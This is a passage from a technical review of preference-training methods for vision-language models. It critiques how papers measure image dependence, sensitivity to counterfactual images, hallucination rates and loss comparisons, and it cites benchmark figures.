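The fraction is the model's improvement over its accuracy with a blank image, divided by the largest improvement possible. A model with 60% accuracy with images and 50% without them gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. But if its accuracy without images drops to 20%, the score rises to 0.30, even though it reads images no better than before. Any measure based on this difference has the same weakness, so it helps to report both accuracies.

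The paper's loss, Pair-DPO, compares the same answer under two real slides with opposite findings. The paper reports that image evidence adds 15.29% for the model trained this way and 2.81% for the best published model. The gap is large, but the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Do gains grow with a benchmark's need for images?

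Wu and colleagues removed the images to measure how much each benchmark depends on them. They tested LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B before S-VCO training and recorded the percentage drop in its score without images. The score fell by only about 4% on ScienceQA, but it depended heavily on the images on LLaVABench, MMVet and MMHalBench. They then compared this dependence with the improvement from each training method.

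S-VCO lowered the ScienceQA score by 1.2% and raised the scores on CVBench by 5.0%, LLaVABench by 14.1% and MMHalBench by 19.7%. DPO and mDPO also tended to help more on benchmarks that depend more on the image, but the trend was steepest for S-VCO. Supervised tuning on the same images and their right answers showed the opposite trend and lowered the LLaVABench score by 5.1%.

This is encouraging, but the measure of dependence gives higher values for open-ended questions. Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test and falls to the chance level of 25% without images, a relative loss of 58%. On an open-ended test, where guessing rarely works, the same model might fall from 60% to 5%, a relative loss of 92%. The second test appears to depend much more on the image, although the model has lost the same information in both. LLaVABench, MMVet and MMHalBench are open-ended tests.

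The analysis also doesn't directly measure the trained model's use of the image, because its figures for how much scores depend on the image come from the base model. Repeating the test without images after S-VCO training would show whether the scores fall further than the base model's did.

### Swapping the image and changing the relevant fact

Replacing the image with an unrelated photo is a weak test, since almost any influence of the image will change the probabilities. A second image with a different right answer is more informative. Xie and colleagues used this kind of image to measure, before and after training, how much more likely a response was with its own image than with the contrasting one.

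*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* uses pairs of slides from different patients with the same cancer type and from the same hospital or other tissue source. A finding such as necrosis is present in slide $m$ and absent in slide $m'$. One measure, sensitivity, is the average distance between the model's answer distributions for the two slides:

$$\mathrm{Sens}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y\big|\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)-\pi_\theta(y\mid m',q)\big|\Big]$$

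Sensitivity ranges from 0 to 2. According to the paper, a model can also score highly by reacting to staining or noise. Greater confidence can raise the score too. If a model gives "present" a probability of 0.6 for one slide and 0.4 for the other, with the remaining probability on "absent", its sensitivity is 0.4. Doubling all its log-odds raises this to 0.77 without changing either answer.

The paper therefore adds directional accuracy. Among the pairs where the model gives different answers for the two slides and one of those answers is correct for $m$, this is the share in which the model gave that answer for $m$ rather than for $m'$. If the changes in answer are unrelated to the finding, directional accuracy is 50%.

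For the bowls of fruit, suppose a model changes its answer on 40 of 100 pairs. In 30 of these, one of the two answers is "lemons", and in 24 the model gave it to the photo of lemons. Directional accuracy is 80%. This ignores the 60 pairs where the answer stayed the same, so a model that changed its answer on one pair and got it right would score 100%. It also gives full credit if the model calls the apples "pears". The measure is useful only alongside the share of pairs where both answers are right. (Even a perfect reader would not change its answer on every pair of slides, because the pathology report describes the whole specimen and each slide shows only a section of it.)

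Yang and colleagues' masked-object benchmark changes a relevant fact in a photo but scores only the edited version. It keeps only the photos for which every model family used for selection mentioned the missing object. This favours apparent improvement, because almost any change in a model's habits will remove some of those errors. The benchmark also includes a photo-description task, where a shorter description is less likely to mention the object. Asking the same question about the original photo, and giving credit only when both answers are right, would fix most of these problems.

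HallusionBench is the most common test in this literature that changes a fact and checks whether the model's answer changes with it. Roughly, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers every version correctly. When a question has two versions with opposite answers, a model that always says "no" gets no credit, and one that guesses "yes" or "no" at random for each version gets credit a quarter of the time.

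### Changing only irrelevant features

None of the preference-training papers described so far appears to report how often an answer stays the same when only something irrelevant changes. The closest results come from tests on damaged photos. *P²-DPO* tested its model on noisy images, but the model had seen the same type of noise in training.

Deng and colleagues tested several methods on R-Bench, which asks questions about distorted photos and their originals. Before preference training, LLaVA-Next-Interleave answered 59.1% correctly with the originals and 56.0% with the distorted photos, a gap of about three points. After training with edited photos, the gap was 3.8 points for DPO, 5.8 for mDPO and 4.0 for IC-VCO. In all twelve of their runs on this model, accuracy rose in both conditions but the gap grew. For LLaVA-OneVision, the gap was 5.8 points before training and between 4.2 and 7.2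 afterwards.

So there is no sign here that any of these losses taught the models to ignore irrelevant changes. But distortion can hide the evidence a question asks about, and then the answer should change. An accuracy gap also doesn't show changes that cancel out, such as ten answers becoming wrong while ten others become right.

A better test would use the same image editor for relevant and irrelevant changes. If putting apples in the bowl changes a model's answer 70% of the time and replacing the tablecloth changes it 5% of the time, the model is responding mostly to the fruit. If replacing the tablecloth changes the answer 50% of the time, the editing itself may cause much of the apparent sensitivity to the fruit. Deng and colleagues' editor took about 14 seconds per photo on one GPU, so a thousand irrelevant edits would take about four hours, plus the time to check them.

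### Why gradients and attention maps are weaker evidence

The four tests measure the model's response, whereas gradients and attention describe the computation that leads to it. Gradients or attention can change without making the response more dependent on the image.

*P²-DPO* (2026) divides the model's parameters into a vision-dominant set and a language-dominant set, and argues that good preference pairs produce larger gradients in the vision-dominant set. It supports this with Fisher information, whose trace is the average squared size of the gradient of the log-probability. According to the paper, this trace tends to be larger when the two responses imply visual features that differ more.

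A large gradient in a visual component's parameters means that changing them would quickly change the response's probability, but it doesn't show whether that change would depend on the image. Suppose the projector adds the same vector to every image's representation. Training could adjust that vector until the response "lemons" became more likely for every photo. The gradient would pass entirely through a visual component, but the learned preference would not depend on the image.

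Bao and colleagues froze the vision encoder when they trained on pairs of charts, yet the model became much better at answering questions about charts. The language model can learn to use visual information that the encoder already provides.

Attention maps have a similar problem. A high score on the bowl means that an attention layer copies a lot of content from those image tokens. But if that content is nearly the same for lemons and apples, or if later layers discard the difference, the answer won't depend on the fruit. The attention results from ACPO and P²-DPO can therefore suggest which image regions to test, and changing those regions would show whether they affect the answer.

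### Fewer hallucinations without better use of the image

Hallucination rates at least measure the response. But a model can lower its rate by leaving out objects that might not be in the image, and it may be able to predict which objects these are from the text alone.

Suppose a model describes kitchens by naming eight objects that it recognises and two that it guesses from the language prior, and each guessed object is present half the time. Then 75% of its descriptions contain at least one hallucination. If the model stops guessing, that rate falls to zero and the average number of real objects it names falls from nine to eight, or by 11%, but it recognises the same objects as before.

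Wang and colleagues report that after Bunny was trained with mDPO, its AMBER hallucination rate fell from 64.9% to 37.7% and its coverage fell from 75.6% to 67.4%, a relative drop of 11%. Bunny may have merely stopped guessing, although its better answers to questions with false premises suggest that it learned something more. The hallucination rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

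mDPO cut LLaVA-v1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER by about ten points without reducing coverage, so a model can hallucinate less without naming fewer real objects. This is better evidence of improvement than a lower hallucination rate that comes with lower coverage.

Ko and colleagues list results for several trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and comparing them across benchmarks shows the problem more clearly. RLAIF-V was trained on feedback from open models, and TPO on responses corrected topic by topic. The Object HalBench column gives the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object, and the HallusionBench column gives accuracy on individual questions.

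| Training | Object HalBench | HallusionBench accuracy | TextVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 46.86% | 58.2% |
| Plain DPO on SENTINEL's pairs | 27.4% | 47.83% | 58.2% |
| C²-DPO | 4.8% | 47.03% | 58.2% |
| TPO | 5.6% | 40.12% | 55.3% |
| RLAIF-V | 7.8% | 35.43% | 55.1% |

RLAIF-V removed about 85% of the hallucinated descriptions, but its HallusionBench accuracy fell by over 11 points. TPO shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. C²-DPO cut the hallucination rate on descriptions by more than 90%, but its HallusionBench accuracy stayed almost the same as the untrained model's. If the model hallucinated less mainly because it read photos better, one would expect at least some improvement on questions about edited images.

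The lower scores do not necessarily mean that RLAIF-V made the model worse at using images. Its 35.43% and the untrained model's score are both below the 50% expected from guessing on balanced yes-or-no questions. A strong tendency towards one answer, or replies that the grader couldn't interpret, could explain part of the drop. The three-point loss on TextVQA is smaller but harder to explain by a bias towards "yes" or "no".

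### Comparing the losses on the same data

Most papers train their own method on their own data, so a better result could come from either. Deng and colleagues avoand this problem by training six methods on the same images and responses. The table gives the overall score, an average over HallusionBench, AMBER, R-Bench, CRPE (which tests recognition of objects and relations) and BLINK (a set of visual perception tasks).

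| Loss | Interleave, generated images | Interleave, edited images | OneVision, generated images | OneVision, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
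| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

The DPO baseline is stronger here than in most papers. Deng and colleagues split each example into two ordinary preference pairs, one for each image, so the response that is right for one image is wrong for the other. Plain DPO has to use the image when the data is balanced in this way. Every method also started from a model already tuned with supervision on the correct responses, and for IC-VCO they added multi-image examples to this tuning. For edited images, they restricted the preference scores to the words that describe the edit.

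On LLaVA-OneVision, the choice of images mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Replacing generated images with edited ones raised DPO's score by 1.11 points. With the edited images, the four earlier remedies beat DPO by only 0.05 to 0.26 points, and IC-VCO beat it by 0.74. Bao and colleagues likewise found only small differences between losses on charts when the counterfactual images were good.

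On LLaVA-Next-Interleave, the choice of loss mattered much more than the edited images. Adding edited images raised DPO's score by only 0.08 points. With the same images, mDPO scored 1.62 points higher than DPO, and IC-VCO scored 2.95 points higher than DPO.

Much of that advantage may come from the anchor rather than from comparing images. The three methods with the highest scores on this model, mDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO, all include an anchor. When Deng and colleagues removed IC-VCO's anchor, its score fell to 61.15, only 0.75 points above DPO. The anchor doesn't reward a model for telling two images apart. The experiment that would test this explanation, DPO with an anchor on the same pairs, is missing.

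The overall score also hides what improved. On LLaVA-OneVision with edited images, IC-VCO did worse than DPO on HallusionBench, where it answered 36.0% of questions correctly in every version, compared with 37.9% for DPO. It was also slightly worse on AMBER on average. R-Bench alone accounts for 0.63 of its 0.74-point lead. The loss with the highest overall score was therefore not the best on the benchmark closest to a change-the-fact test. (DPO's 37.9% is itself a large improvement on the 25.0% before training, although the supervised tuning may have contributed.)

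On LLaVA-Next-Interleave, IC-VCO beat DPO on this measure, 33.1% to 30.1%. Its largest gain there was on BLINK, from 44.7% to 49.4%. Many BLINK questions include several images, and IC-VCO is the only one of the six methods that trains on prompts with two images. Part of this gain may therefore come from practice with the format.

Deng and colleagues were testing their own method, IC-VCO, and they report a single score for each combination, with no repeated runs or error bars. Choosing tokens without randomness makes the evaluation repeatable but doesn't show how much the score would vary between training runs. They also left out SymMPO's ordinary DPO term, because it needs extra rejected responses, and took the baselines' remaining settings from the original papers rather than tuning them for these models. Changing a threshold in IC-VCO moved its score by up to 0.23 points, so the differences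 between DPO and the four earlier remedies on LLaVA-OneVision are probably too small to rank them.
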